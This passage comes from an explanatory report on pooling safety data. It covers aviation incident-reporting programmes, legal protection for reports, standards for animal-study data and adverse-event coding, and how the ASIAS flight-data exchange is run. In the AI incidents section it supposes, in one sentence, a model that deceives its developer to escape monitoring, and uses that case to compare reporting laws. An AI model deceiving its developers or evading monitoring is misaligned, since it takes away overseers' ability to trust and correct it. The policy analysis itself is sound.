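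These laws restrict what the FAA releases, but they do not stop a court from ordering an airline to produce its own copies. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In a court case over the crash, a judge ordered the release of Comair's ASAP reports, and a federal district judge upheld the order in 2008. According to *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World*, he reasoned that Congress could have made such reports confidential but had never done so. The Foundation's lawyer proposed giving them the same protection that keeps transcripts of cockpit voice recordings out of court.

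An airline that sets up a reporting programme therefore has to assume that a court may read its files. NASA avoids this problem by destroying the names, but an airline can't easily do this while it is still retraining the people involved.

### How four airlines lost their programmes

In the unions' view, the FAA kept its side of the ASAP bargain better than some employers did. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in 2006, and pilots at American, Comair and US Airways followed in late 2008. In each case the airline and the union disagreed about when the company could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. Both sides said they supported ASAP and wanted it back.

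These disputes led to shutdowns because the FAA had launched ASAP as an experiment, and each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. A union that was unhappy about discipline could end the programme by not signing, and so could an airline. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably not have arisen without the renewal requirement. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, disagreed, arguing that the programmes depend on trust between particular people, who have to rebuild it when someone new arrives.

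Delta and its pilots agreed in January 2009 to restart a revised programme, modelled on the one already running at Northwest, with which Delta had just merged. The FAA then urged American and US Airways to settle their own disputes, according to ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

The FAA has since changed the rule. By 2020 ASAP programmes no longer expired, and the parties instead reviewed them every two years. This keeps the regular discussion Kay wanted without the deadline Nolen blamed. But any party may still withdraw at any time and for any reason, so a union can leave if its members think the company is using their reports against them. Comair's mechanics withdrew in 2010. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that their union said it no longer believed anyone would run the programme according to the rules.

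### Whether protection brings in more reports

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days, 2,568 in March 1996 and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million and says the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and that record probably encourages people to report.

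The growth has other causes besides protection. People can now file online. Airlines can also forward ASAP reports to NASA automatically, so some of the increase may come from employees who reported only to their airline. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, although the protections had not changed.

It is also hard to tell how many people report mainly to escape a penalty. AOPA calls it a myth that most do, and notes that about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule. But the other 58% may involve a violation, so the people who filed them may have had something to gain. The 42% still show that many people will report a hazard even when they don't need the waiver, perhaps because they trust NASA to keep their names confidential.

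Use also varies by job. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics sent 260. One possible explanation is that a mechanic's error may leave a paper trail that points to one person. NASA was already looking for ways to get more mechanics to report in 1996.

The Flight Safety Foundation and others have estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World reports this estimate without explaining how they reached it, and the Foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, so the figure is better read as a strong opinion than as a measurement.

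A fall in the number of reports doesn't show that flying has become safer, either. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs ASAP programmes for charter companies. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, with the monthly number dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather had raised the earlier figures or that safety had improved, but acknowledged that employees might simply have reported less. AIN thought reduced reporting was the more likely explanation, because the number of reports to NASA had stayed high. To see whether errors had become rarer, an airline would need evidence that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, such as flight recordings.

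### Whether protection hides wrongdoing

Some critics think these protections go too far. An FAA inspector complained that a committee had accepted a fatal accident into ASAP, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general opened an audit, published as *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009). The auditors called ASAP potentially valuable but found that weak guidance from the FAA had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse". AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) reports that they wanted the agency to make clear that the programme was not an amnesty. Secrecy could also prevent people who lost relatives in a crash from learning that the airline had known about a hazard and done nothing.

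Defenders reply that most of this evidence would not exist without protection. In 2008, a review team appointed by the transportation secretary found that industry representatives and regulators unanimously supported the voluntary programmes, and concluded that most of the information would never surface if people did not volunteer it. The rules also protect the report more than the event, so if the committee excludes a pilot for recklessness, the FAA can still build a case from radar data or a controller's account. The public can also search thousands of NASA reports with the names removed.

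This reply is convincing for honest mistakes that only the crew knew about, because punishing people who admit them would mainly teach others to stay silent. The reply is less convincing when the public wants to know about a company rather than a pilot. Reports without names can show that a hazard exists but not which airline has failed to deal with it, and passengers have a fair claim to know that.

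Accidents are the hardest case. NASA excludes them, but the FAA's 2020 list of exclusions for ASAP does not mention them. Once people have died, the public has a stronger claim to the facts, and investigators depend less on a confession because they have wreckage and flight recorders. But *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, argues that crew members who survive an accident often withhold information because the consequences of admitting an error could be so serious. Excluding accidents makes it easier to hold people to account, but investigators may then never learn why the crew made the mistake.

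## Agreeing on common definitions and data formats

Protection brings in more reports, but two companies can still describe the same thing in different words, units or categories. Adding up such records gives a total that looks precise but may be badly wrong. The kidney consortium had a minor version of this problem when its outside pathologist graded slides on a different scale from the one the companies had used. The problem is much larger when thousands of studies are pooled.

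### One liver lesion under two names

Suppose two drug companies each hold records on 1,000 control rats, which received no drug. At each company, pathologists saw fat droplets in the liver cells of 80 rats. Company A's pathologists recorded this as "fatty change", and Company B's recorded it as "lipidosis". A toxicologist who searches the combined records for "fatty change" will find only Company A's 80 rats.

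| | Company A | Company B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rats | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rats with fatty livers | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Rats the search finds | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Apparent rate | 8% | 0% | 4% |

The true rate is 8%, so the pool gives a worse answer than Company A's records alone. Now suppose that two of the ten rats on the highest dose of a new drug have fatty livers. If a share p of untreated rats have the lesion anyway, the chance of seeing at least two cases in ten by luck is:

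P(X ≥ 2) = 1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

This comes to 6% with the wrong rate and 19% with the right one. A company relying on the pool might blame its drug for something that is common in healthy rats.

A list of synonyms would fix this error, but it would not help if Company B's pathologists had used "vacuolation" for any small clear space in a cell, whether it held fat or something else. Somebody would have to look at the slides again to separate the cases. Companies therefore have to agree on both the name and when to use it.

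Merging related terms also changed the results in real records. In *sendigR*, Snyder, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) searched data on 873 control animals for "increased cellularity", an unusually large number of cells in a tissue. They found it in 6 lungs and 21 spleens. After they merged related terms, the counts were 56 and 24, so the finding went from much rarer in the lung than in the spleen to more than twice as common. Part of the change came from merging a term that was already approved on its own, for an increase in a type of immune cell in the lung. Merging it was a choice rather than a correction, and the right choice depends on the question being studied.

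### A format and a vocabulary for animal studies

The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit, wrote the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data, or SEND, which covers animal studies. SEND splits each study into tables with fixed column names, such as one for body weights and another for findings under the microscope. Each row in the laboratory results table holds one measurement from one animal, with the name of the test, the type of sample, the original value and unit, and the value converted to a standard unit. For many columns, companies must choose from a list of approved terms.

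CDISC had a full version ready in 2011, but companies had little reason to convert their data until the FDA required it. The rule covered studies begun after 17 December 2016 if they supported an application to sell a drug, and studies begun after 17 December 2017 if they supported a commercial application to test one in people (Crandall 2019, *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria*). The FDA's centre for biological products followed in March 2023.

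The change was expensive for companies that had no suitable systems. The *Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND) eGuide*, from the testing contractor Charles River, quotes FDA estimates that some applicants would spend $350,000 to $1 million on hardware and software, $500,000 to $1 million on initial data operations, and $100,000 to $250,000 on training. These total $950,000 to $2.25 million. Companies still complied. FDA's *CDER SEND Webinar June 2020* (2020) shows that applications to begin human trials with SEND data rose from 21 in 2017 to 493 in 2019, and that the agency's drug centre now holds more than 10,000 SEND datasets.

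SEND has a column for recording lesions, but pathologists still have to agree on how to define each one. Their societies do this through the International Harmonization of Nomenclature and Diagnostic Criteria, known as INHAND. According to goRENI's *Background*, the American Society of Toxicologic Pathology and RITA, a European group that ran a shared database of companies' animal data, began separate efforts in the late 1980s. RITA's work on tumours became an international classification. In *INHAND*, Kaufmann, Nolte and colleagues (2005) set out the European view of a joint project, and the British and Japanese societies joined the following year. The project started with rats and mice and has since added dogs, monkeys, minipigs, rabbits and fish. According to INHAND's rules (2025), its steering committee also advises on SEND's list of pathology terms, so names that pathologists agreed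 among themselves can become part of a format that the FDA requires.

A required format does not guarantee consistent data. Snyder and colleagues, who work at the FDA and several companies, report that testing contractors apply SEND differently and use different versions of it. Companies may also add their own entries to some of SEND's lists of terms.

Even a correct background rate can be misread. In another example from the same paper, one of ten rats on a high dose has dead liver tissue, and none of the other thirty does. About 2% of untreated rats of that age have the condition, so the paper concludes that the drug probably caused it. But at a rate of 2%, a group of ten has an 18% chance of at least one case even without the drug, which is too high to support that conclusion. In older rats the rate is about 8%, which raises the chance to 57%. Pooling records without matching the animals'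 ages can therefore mislead even when everyone uses the same word for the condition.

### Reports of side effects in people

Doctors and patients describe side effects in everyday language. To count their reports, companies and regulators code each one with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, developed MedDRA in the 1990s from a British regulator's dictionary.

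MedDRA arranges medical terms in five levels. If a patient reports "feeling queasy", the coder finds that phrase at the lowest level, under the preferred term "nausea", which sits within two broader groups and finally within "gastrointestinal disorders". An analyst can count reports at any level. Counting by a narrow term may miss related cases, while a broad one may include so many common complaints that a rare reaction is hard to notice, so ICH also publishes ready-made searches that gather the terms for a condition such as liver injury.

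A second ICH standard, E2B, sets out the electronic form for each case, with separate fields for the patient, the drug, the reaction, the dates and the outcome. ICH first agreed on it in 1997. The European Union and Japan require companies to use MedDRA when they report side effects, and the EU has required the current version of E2B since June 2022. The FDA uses MedDRA to code the reports in its database. Regulators get MedDRA free, while companies pay a yearly fee that rises with their revenue and have to keep up with two new releases a year.

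These standards still do not reveal how often a side effect occurs, because nobody knows how many patients had it and did not report it, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug. Analysts work around this by comparing shares of reports:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ the same share for all other drugs

If 4% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, against 1% for other drugs, the ratio is 4, and someone should investigate. The ratio is only a warning sign, since publicity about a drug can prompt more reports. But analysts can calculate it without knowing how many patients took the drug, as long as each report names the drug and uses an agreed name for the reaction.

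### Reusing control animals: the VICT3R project

Animal safety studies usually have four groups, as the kidney studies did, and one of them, the control group, receives only the liquid that carries the drug. Companies have run these control groups for decades under broadly similar conditions. VICT3R, a European project that began in September 2024, aims to replace some or all new control animals with records from past studies, which it calls virtual control groups. Control records are also well suited to sharing because the animals never received the company's compound.

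The project aims to use up to 25% fewer animals per study. Sanz, Matyjasiak and colleagues (2025), in *Transitional initiatives for advancing the phasing out of the use of animals*, cite an estimate that studies done before the first human trials of drugs for the US market use at least 15,200 control animals a year. They acknowledge that virtual control groups could not replace all of these animals. The project has 37 partner organisations, 23 from industry, and will run until February 2028. Bringezu, in *VICT3R Virtual Control Groups*, puts the budget at about €31 million, of which the EU pays €13.5 million.

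Each company converts its older studies to SEND before handing them over. Project staff look for gaps, duplicates and contradictions, and the company approves the cleaned version before it enters the database. By December 2025 the database held data on 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies, according to *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data* (Dammann, Vaas and colleagues, 2026).

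An earlier version, with data from five companies, needed a lot of cleaning. *Retrospective analysis of clinical laboratory parameters in Han Wistar rat controls* (Kellner, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut 821 names for laboratory tests to 136, and 125 units of measurement to 24. Some errors remained, including seven creatinine readings from one company that were more than a hundred times higher than the next highest reading. The team excluded these readings, which were perhaps entered in the wrong unit.

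Real differences between the companies' data also remained, which a common format can reveal but not remove. For blood glucose in male rats, which company supplied the data explained 33% of the variation left unexplained by other factors, while body weight explained 2%. Differences in diet, equipment and laboratory methods may all contribute.

To build a virtual control group, analysts look for past control animals of the same strain and sex, from the same laboratory and breeder, usually within the previous five years. They also match housing, length of dosing and starting weight. To test the method, four companies replaced the real control groups in 28 finished studies of five species with virtual ones. In most of the rat studies, they drew 100 virtual groups at random from the matching animals and compared each with the treated rats. Toxicologists then judged whether any change in the results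 mattered.

EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)* (2026) covers only the eight rat studies. In all eight, the virtual group led to the same "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm. Some individual findings disappeared and others appeared, but none of these differences would have changed that dose. The agency proposed accepting virtual groups in preliminary rat studies, which help companies choose doses for the main safety studies. Public comment on the draft closed on 12 May 2026.

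The result is encouraging, but it rests on only eight studies. A method that gave the wrong dose in 31% of studies would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The review was also not blind, because the original study directors, who knew the first results, decided whether a lost or new finding would have mattered. Only one study tested whether damage healed after dosing stopped. These limits matter less in a preliminary study, because the main study that follows can catch a mistake. EMA nonetheless advised the project to aim directly for full replacement in the main studies, according to Bringezu, and the partners were still asking the FDA whether it would support even the preliminary use.

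The usable pool is also smaller than 100,000 animals. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* identifies the variety of liquids used to carry the drugs as a major obstacle, because it splits the matching animals into smaller groups. A change in a laboratory's animal diet or anaesthetic can also make records from only two years earlier unsuitable. Dammann and colleagues propose replacing the fixed five-year limit with a statistical test for such changes.

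### Accident categories and raw flight recordings

Aviation has a shared vocabulary for accidents and serious incidents. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, set up a joint group of government and industry experts to write it. In the CAST/ICAO taxonomy, a "runway excursion" means an aircraft veered off or overran the runway. TWA Flight 514 would count as "controlled flight into terrain", because the crew flew a working aircraft into a mountain. ICAO uses the categories in its accident records.

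One accident can belong to several categories. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, investigators record both events. If one airline recorded only the engine failure and another recorded only the loss of control, they would appear to have different problems even if their accidents were alike. Recording both events avoids this, although the category totals then add up to more than the number of accidents.

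These categories help much less with ordinary flights, where someone has to decide how abnormal a flight must be to count. Suppose Airline A counts an approach as too steep if the aircraft descends faster than 1,000 feet per minute at any moment in the last 1,000 feet. Airline B counts it only if this lasts five seconds and happens in the last 500 feet. If Airline A then reports 40 cases per 1,000 approaches and Airline B reports 10, nobody can tell from these figures whose crews fly more steeply, or convert one count into the other.

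With the raw recordings, an analyst can apply one definition to both airlines. If it proves too strict, the analyst can change it and rerun it on years of old flights. This is the main advantage over counts, which cannot be recalculated once the recordings are gone. Some differences remain, because one aircraft may record its descent rate more often than another and catch a brief peak that the other misses. Airlines also have to trust whoever receives the recordings, which reveal far more than counts. Somebody still has to write the definition, and before the 2025 collision over Washington there was no agreed definition of a "close call".

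### AI incidents have categories but no common measure of use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legal rights. A "hazard", the nearest equivalent to a near miss, is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

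The OECD's staff collected 88 questions from four existing systems and kept 29 for its reporting form. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the systems, and the staff chose the other 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the AI system are optional. The form is non-binding, so governments can change or ignore it.

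Two of the OECD's sources were public collections of incidents. Editors at the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative review each case in its AI Incident Database, while the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor has drawn its cases from news reports. Both are useful for finding examples, but they cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use AI and how interested journalists are. They also omit failures that developers notice but do not disclose.

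Governments have begun to write their own reporting rules, with different definitions. Suppose a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring but hurts nobody. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the developer must report the deception if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, so the same event might not qualify, even though the European Commission has published a reporting template for the most capable models. It could count as a hazard on the OECD's form. Because the definitions differ, adding up the three sets of reports would produce the same error as in the fatty liver example.

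Researchers have not settled the matter either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals differ and even conflict in their design and goals. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, suggest standard contents for mandatory reports. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, find no working criteria for deciding when one country's incident needs an international response.

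Better categories would still leave AI without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which the incidents occurred. Airlines can divide accidents by flights, and drug trials can divide side effects by patient-years, the number of patients multiplied by how long each took the drug. Developers have several possible measures, and the choice can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, one company runs a chatbot and another runs agents that work alone for an hour at a time:

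| | Chatbot | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Average length of a session | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Incidents per million sessions | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Incidents per million hours | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The agents look twenty times worse per session but three times better per hour. Neither measure accounts for what the AI was allowed to do, which may matter more than either. The OECD form has only an optional question about how widely the system is used, with answers ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. The Frontier Model Forum's categories for the information its members exchange don't provide a measure of use either.

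Drug regulators can look for safety problems without knowing how many people take a drug. They compare the share of the drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the share for other drugs. AI analysts could try the same method, but they would need to know which model each report concerns, and the OECD has made that information optional.

### Whether standards have to come first

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a form before they build their reporting systems, because aligning them afterwards would be costly and inefficient. The history of SEND gives this view some support. Instem, a software company that takes part in VICT3R, says that a regulatory requirement made virtual control groups possible by opening up data held in separate systems. Instem has a commercial interest in SEND, but the dates are consistent with its account, since VICT3R began almost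 eight years after the FDA's first deadline.

Other evidence suggests that companies can pool their data first and develop the standard from it. RITA's members were already running a shared database when they worked out common names for tumours. The five companies in the earlier control-animal database contributed studies going back to 1988, more than twenty years before the 2011 version of SEND. Combining the studies was laborious, but it showed the team exactly where the companies differed, including that laboratories had 821 names for their tests. A committee writing the standard without any data might not have anticipated that much variation.

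Both views are partly right, because some mistakes are easier to fix later than others. The team could translate old names and convert old units, but it could not recover the ages of individual rats, which companies had rarely recorded. It used body weight as a rough substitute. AI developers could therefore start pooling data before they agree on every category of harm, provided they keep the original records and note the date, model version and amount of use from the beginning. The OECD's form prioritizes the wrong fields. It requires the type and severity of harm, which someone could reclassify later from a good description, but leaves the date and version optional.

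## Choosing who holds the data: the airline programme ASIAS

Even when airlines agree on what counts as an unstable approach, somebody has to apply that definition to all their recordings. Few airlines would hand the recordings to a competitor, or to an agency that can fine them. When US airlines began combining their data through ASIAS in October 2007, they gave it to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

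The Comair crash at Lexington had recently shown why airlines needed to pool their records. After the crash, FAA analysts searched 5.4 million records, most of them in government databases, and found 116 earlier cases of crews using or nearly using the wrong runway. Jay Pardee, who directed the FAA's safety analysis office, told Rosenkrans that any single airline's records would probably have revealed no more than one of these cases. The search took ten days, and Pardee said it would have been impossible six to eight months earlier because it relied on new methods for searching written reports.

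ASIAS says it started with seven airlines. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, quotes a MITRE manager who remembers four, and the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 11 in *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013). The counts may differ because some airlines signed before they supplied any data. The FAA (2020) told Congress that by 2020 the programme had 45 airlines and 98 business operators, and that its store of flight recordings had grown from under one million to over 31 million. The programme now has more than 220 operators. Since 46 airlines already account for over 99% of US airline operations, most of the recent growth has come from business jets, flight schools and helicopters.

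### Why the airlines accepted MITRE

MITRE runs the FAA's aviation research centre, one of several US "federally funded research and development centers". The government pays these centres for long-term work and bars them from competing with private companies for most other federal contracts. MITRE does not compete with airlines, so it gains nothing from learning which one burns the least fuel. It also has no power to fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence.

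Using MITRE also kept the data away from journalists. An operator joins by signing a memorandum with MITRE rather than with the FAA. In *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015), MITRE engineer Jeff Mittelman explains that the FAA does not possess the data and so cannot be made to release them under freedom-of-information law. NASA similarly protects pilots by returning the strip with their names. But MITRE keeps the data, so its arrangement offers less protection against a court order than NASA's.

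MITRE is more independent of the airlines than of the FAA, which pays it. In 2022 the FAA renewed MITRE's contract to run the research centre for another nine years, according to MITRE (2022). The ASIAS website describes MITRE as "uniquely positioned" for the role and free of any conflict of interest, but MITRE produced the website under an FAA contract, according to ASIAS's *Copyright Notice* (2025).

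The airlines' behaviour is better evidence of trust. Corey Stephens of the FAA said in 2015 that some members had left ASIAS after mergers and bankruptcies, but none because anyone had misused their data. Stephens was recruiting new members at the time, but pilots' unions had publicly abandoned ASAP programmes when they thought employers had broken the rules. A serious breach of ASIAS would probably have led to similar departures.

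Other industries have since copied the arrangement. MITRE has analysed pooled insurance claims for signs of fraud, and has used car makers' data to study how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes.

### From a flight recording to a shared finding

At first, the airlines would not let their recordings leave their own data centres. Analysts therefore sent each question to servers at every airline. Suppose they wanted to know how often aircraft approaching a certain airport triggered ground-proximity warnings. One airline's server might return 12 warnings in 3,000 approaches and another's 5 in 1,000. Software removed identifying details and encrypted the totals before sending them to MITRE, which added them up and stored the result.

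Leaving the recordings with the airlines protected them but made the analysis slow and awkward. According to the FAA, the airlines agreed to a central system once they trusted the programme, and by 2015 MITRE was storing members' data itself. A new exchange in another industry could start the same way, leaving the data with the firms until they trust the custodian to hold it.

The airlines took another step in 2015, when they agreed that analysts could combine different records of the same flight, which ASIAS calls fusion. It works roughly as follows:

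1. MITRE removes identifying details, such as the aircraft's tail number and any names in the crew's report.
2. Software joins the radar tracks from different parts of the flight into one continuous path.
3. Analysts add the flight recording, reports from the crew and controllers, and the weather.
4. They look for patterns across many such flights and release only combined results.

Analysts need a shared label to match records without names. The usual technique is to replace each flight number with a code that is the same in every source and that analysts cannot turn back into the flight number. Fused data are still hard to make anonymous, because flight-tracking websites publish the paths of most airliners. Anyone who saw the exact path and time of a flight in the fused data could probably work out which flight it was. The airlines therefore rely more on MITRE's control over who sees the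 detailed records than on removing names.

The programme's first full study, which began in December 2007, showed why combining sources is useful. Flight recordings had revealed clusters of terrain warnings at several airports near mountains, but not why so many aircraft were flying where the warnings sounded. Radar tracks and maps of the lowest altitudes that controllers could assign explained much of this. Controllers were giving some crews sharp turns and steep descents, and some aircraft dropped below those altitudes. Older warning software may also have been more prone to unnecessary alerts, which are dangerous because a pilot who hears too many may hesitate when one is real. In 2009 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted three remedies based on the study.

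### Who decides what analysts may study

The memorandum sets out how MITRE will remove identifying details from the data and what MITRE may do with it. Members may use what they learn only for safety. Mittelman listed commercial, competitive, punitive and legal uses as forbidden, so an airline cannot advertise that it has fewer unstable approaches than a named rival. Members also cannot see each other's data, so an airline could not make that comparison anyway. Members pay no fee, but each must keep supplying at least one type of data, such as flight recordings or crew reports.

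For most of the programme's history, an executive board of FAA and industry representatives set policy and approved each major study. Teams of members proposed the topics. Members could look up processed results on a private website at any time, but only people working on an approved study could see more of the underlying data. The website was useful by itself. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the NBAA's safety committee, used it to assess the risk of running off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway, and found which runways had the problem.

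The board has since become the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which also oversees the safety teams for airlines, private flying and helicopters. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), it has one chair from industry and one from the government, whom the head of the FAA selects. An ASIAS working group now makes the initial assessment of a possible hazard. A second group then decides whether to enter the hazard in a national registry and study it further. If the hazard proves real, the USAST assigns it to the safety team for that kind of flying, which looks for a remedy. Operators can decide whether to adopt the remedy.

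### What an airline learns from a benchmark

Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare themselves with the average for all members. In this invented example, an airline looks up its unstable approaches for one year. Many of its flights go to Airport M, which is in the mountains. The totals for all members include the airline's own flights.

| | Airline: approaches | Airline: unstable | Airline: rate per 1,000 | All members: approaches | All members: unstable | All members: rate per 1,000 |
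|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport M | 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Other airports | 8,000 | 120 | 15 | 480,000 | 4,800 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 220 | 22 | 500,000 | 5,800 | 11.6 |

The airline's overall rate is nearly twice the average, which might suggest that its pilots are poorly trained. But at Airport M they do no better or worse than everyone else. To see how much of the gap comes from flying there so often, the airline can apply the average rates to its own mix of airports:

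expected unstable approaches = 2,000 × 0.050 + 8,000 × 0.010 = 180

That is 18 per 1,000, so 6.4 points of the 10.4-point gap come from where the airline flies. The other 4 come from its higher rate at other airports, where it had 120 unstable approaches instead of the expected 80. The count would usually vary by chance by only about 9 either way, so the airline should examine its training and procedures. It should leave Airport M to the FAA and the safety team, because a local change there might help every airline.

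The airline cannot tell from the average whether it is unusual. An average of 10 could mean that nearly every airline is close to 10, or that half are near 5 and half near 15. In the second case, many airlines have rates like its own and some competitors know how to do much better, but the benchmark does not identify them. Twice a year, members can ask one another at closed meetings called InfoShare, where airlines describe their problems and how they tried to fix them. About 800 people attended in 2015, and Charbonneau considered the meetings probably the best part of membership. ASIAS analysts then search the pooled data for the problems that speakers have raised.

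A carelessly designed benchmark can also reveal a single company's data. If only one other airline flew to Airport M, the first airline could subtract its own figures from the total and learn that its rival had 900 unstable approaches out of 18,000. A custodian therefore has to withhold or merge figures that come from too few companies.

### Other possible custodians

The United States has one aviation regulator, which made a single national programme fairly simple, but in the Asia-Pacific region each country regulates its own airlines. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* describes a three-year trial that began there in 2017. Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and Singapore paid for it. The Flight Safety Foundation wrote the rules, and MITRE analysed the data, which included airline records already submitted to the International Air Transport Association (IATA),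 the airlines' trade body. The first study found that collision risk was concentrated near national borders, where one country's data alone would be least helpful.

IATA also runs its own pool, the Flight Data eXchange, for airlines around the world. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads Data4Safety, a partnership with airlines, manufacturers, national authorities and pilots' representatives.

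| | ASIAS | Flight Data eXchange | Data4Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | US government | IATA | European public money |
| Custodian | MITRE, a non-profit | IATA, a trade body | EASA, a regulator |
| Main users of the results | Members and the FAA | Airlines that contribute | EASA and its partners |

A trade body such as IATA can easily include airlines from many countries, and they may trust it more than they trust any government. But IATA also lobbies for airlines, so outsiders have less reason to believe it if it reports that a hazard is minor. It also cannot redesign an approach to a runway or change how controllers work. EASA can write rules in response to what it finds, but airlines may worry about giving their data to a regulator. That worry is probably weaker in Europe than it would be in the United States, because national authorities, rather than EASA, license most European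 pilots and oversee most airlines.

MITRE's role as custodian avoids the main weakness of both. The FAA can act on the results without holding the recordings, and MITRE does not represent the airlines. The modernisation of ASIAS may be changing this arrangement.

### What has changed since 2025

ASIAS began to introduce a new system in 2025. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper for an ICAO meeting that June, the FAA announced that it had deployed the system, ASIAS 3.0. The old system took in and analysed data too slowly and could not easily handle new kinds of aircraft. The new one uses machine learning to flag unusual flights and possible hazards, which human experts then assess. Members should also be able to combine their own safety records with the FAA's and design their own benchmarks.

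ASIAS 3.0 shares a platform with the Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP), which the FAA built for its own use. In its paper, the FAA calls them "two sides of the same coin" and promises that the old principles still apply, including voluntary reporting, removing identifying details and using the data only for safety. The paper also describes access controls and secure areas for analysis, but it does not mention MITRE or explain who holds the airlines' recordings.

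MITRE had expected its job to change. McCollum's article, written for the programme's 15th anniversary, mentions an FAA plan to "modernize and migrate the system" and a "new role" for MITRE, but explains neither. In *Analytics for Safety of NAS* (2024), the FAA asked technology companies what they could offer and said it wanted to build on commercial products. The ASIAS website still called MITRE the prime partner as of July 2026, so MITRE appears to remain involved, but it is unclear whether it is still the only custodian. An airline deciding whether to join should ask who can open its files and who holds the encryption keys, because a shared platform can be as private as a separate one or much less private.

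The FAA has strengthened the legal protection for information that does reach it. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order of 28 October 2026 that generally exempts material volunteered through the USAST from freedom-of-information requests. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments and records of meetings, with exceptions for matters such as crime and recklessness. The 2025 proposal would also have denied protection to anything that showed a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", a phrase broad enough to cover many honest mistakes. The order is useful, but a future FAA could revise it. Recordings that the agency never holds are safer because it cannot release them.

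### What the model costs

Because the government pays for ASIAS, small operators can join, and no airline can threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a finding. But the programme has to wait for federal budgets, as the FAA acknowledged to Congress in 2020. The agency was then planning to replace the system, partly because analysts were still merging data by hand, and expected to start using ASIAS 2.0 in 2021. By March 2023 it was showing contractors its requirements for ASIAS 3.0, in *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) Architecture and Advanced Analytic Capabilities* (2023). The budget may not explain the whole delay, since the FAA also had to review the design and persuade members to accept it.

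Approval by committee can be slow too. Members had completed ten major studies by August 2015, nearly eight years after the programme began. A study of business aviation needed approval from both the executive board and the safety committee for private flying. ASIAS completed its first major study of private flying in 2019, six years after those operators began to join. But the board approved the terrain study within about two months of the programme's launch, and analysts finished it the next year. Requiring approval also gives airlines a reason to share detailed records, because they know nobody will search the records for an unexpected purpose. A new exchange could keep that assurance and save time by approving routine types of question in advance.

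Secrecy is harder to fix. Stephens said the FAA could not see which operator the data came from, and as late as 2021 its inspectors, who oversee individual airlines, could not even see national trends. ASIAS may use its data only for hazards that affect the whole system. If one airline had five times the average rate of unstable approaches, it would see this in its benchmark, but the programme could not report it to the FAA or to passengers.

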